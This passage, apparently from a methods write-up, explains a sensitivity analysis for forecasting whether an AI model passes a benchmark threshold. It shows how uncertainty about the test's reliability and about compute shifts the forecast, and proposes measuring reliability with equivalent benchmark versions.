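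The last two rows are a sensitivity analysis, in which the forecaster changes one uncertain assumption at a time. Both rows use a factor of ten as one standard deviation of compute. Uncertainty about the compute figure or *a* affects the forecast less here than uncertainty about the test's reliability. A forecaster who considers the two reliabilities equally likely should forecast about 20%, but should also publish the 9.5% and 32% forecasts so that a reader who knows more about the test can choose between them.

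A less reliable test moves the estimate towards what compute predicts, which can raise or lower the forecast. For a model with average compute and a score of 1.4, lowering the test's reliability from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the chance of passing from 13% to about 6%.

The forecaster should next find out how reliable the score is. An evaluator could give this model and several similar ones two equivalent versions of the benchmark, under the developer's conditions, and see how closely the results agree. The model's second score would also narrow the forecast, however reliable the scores turned out to be.
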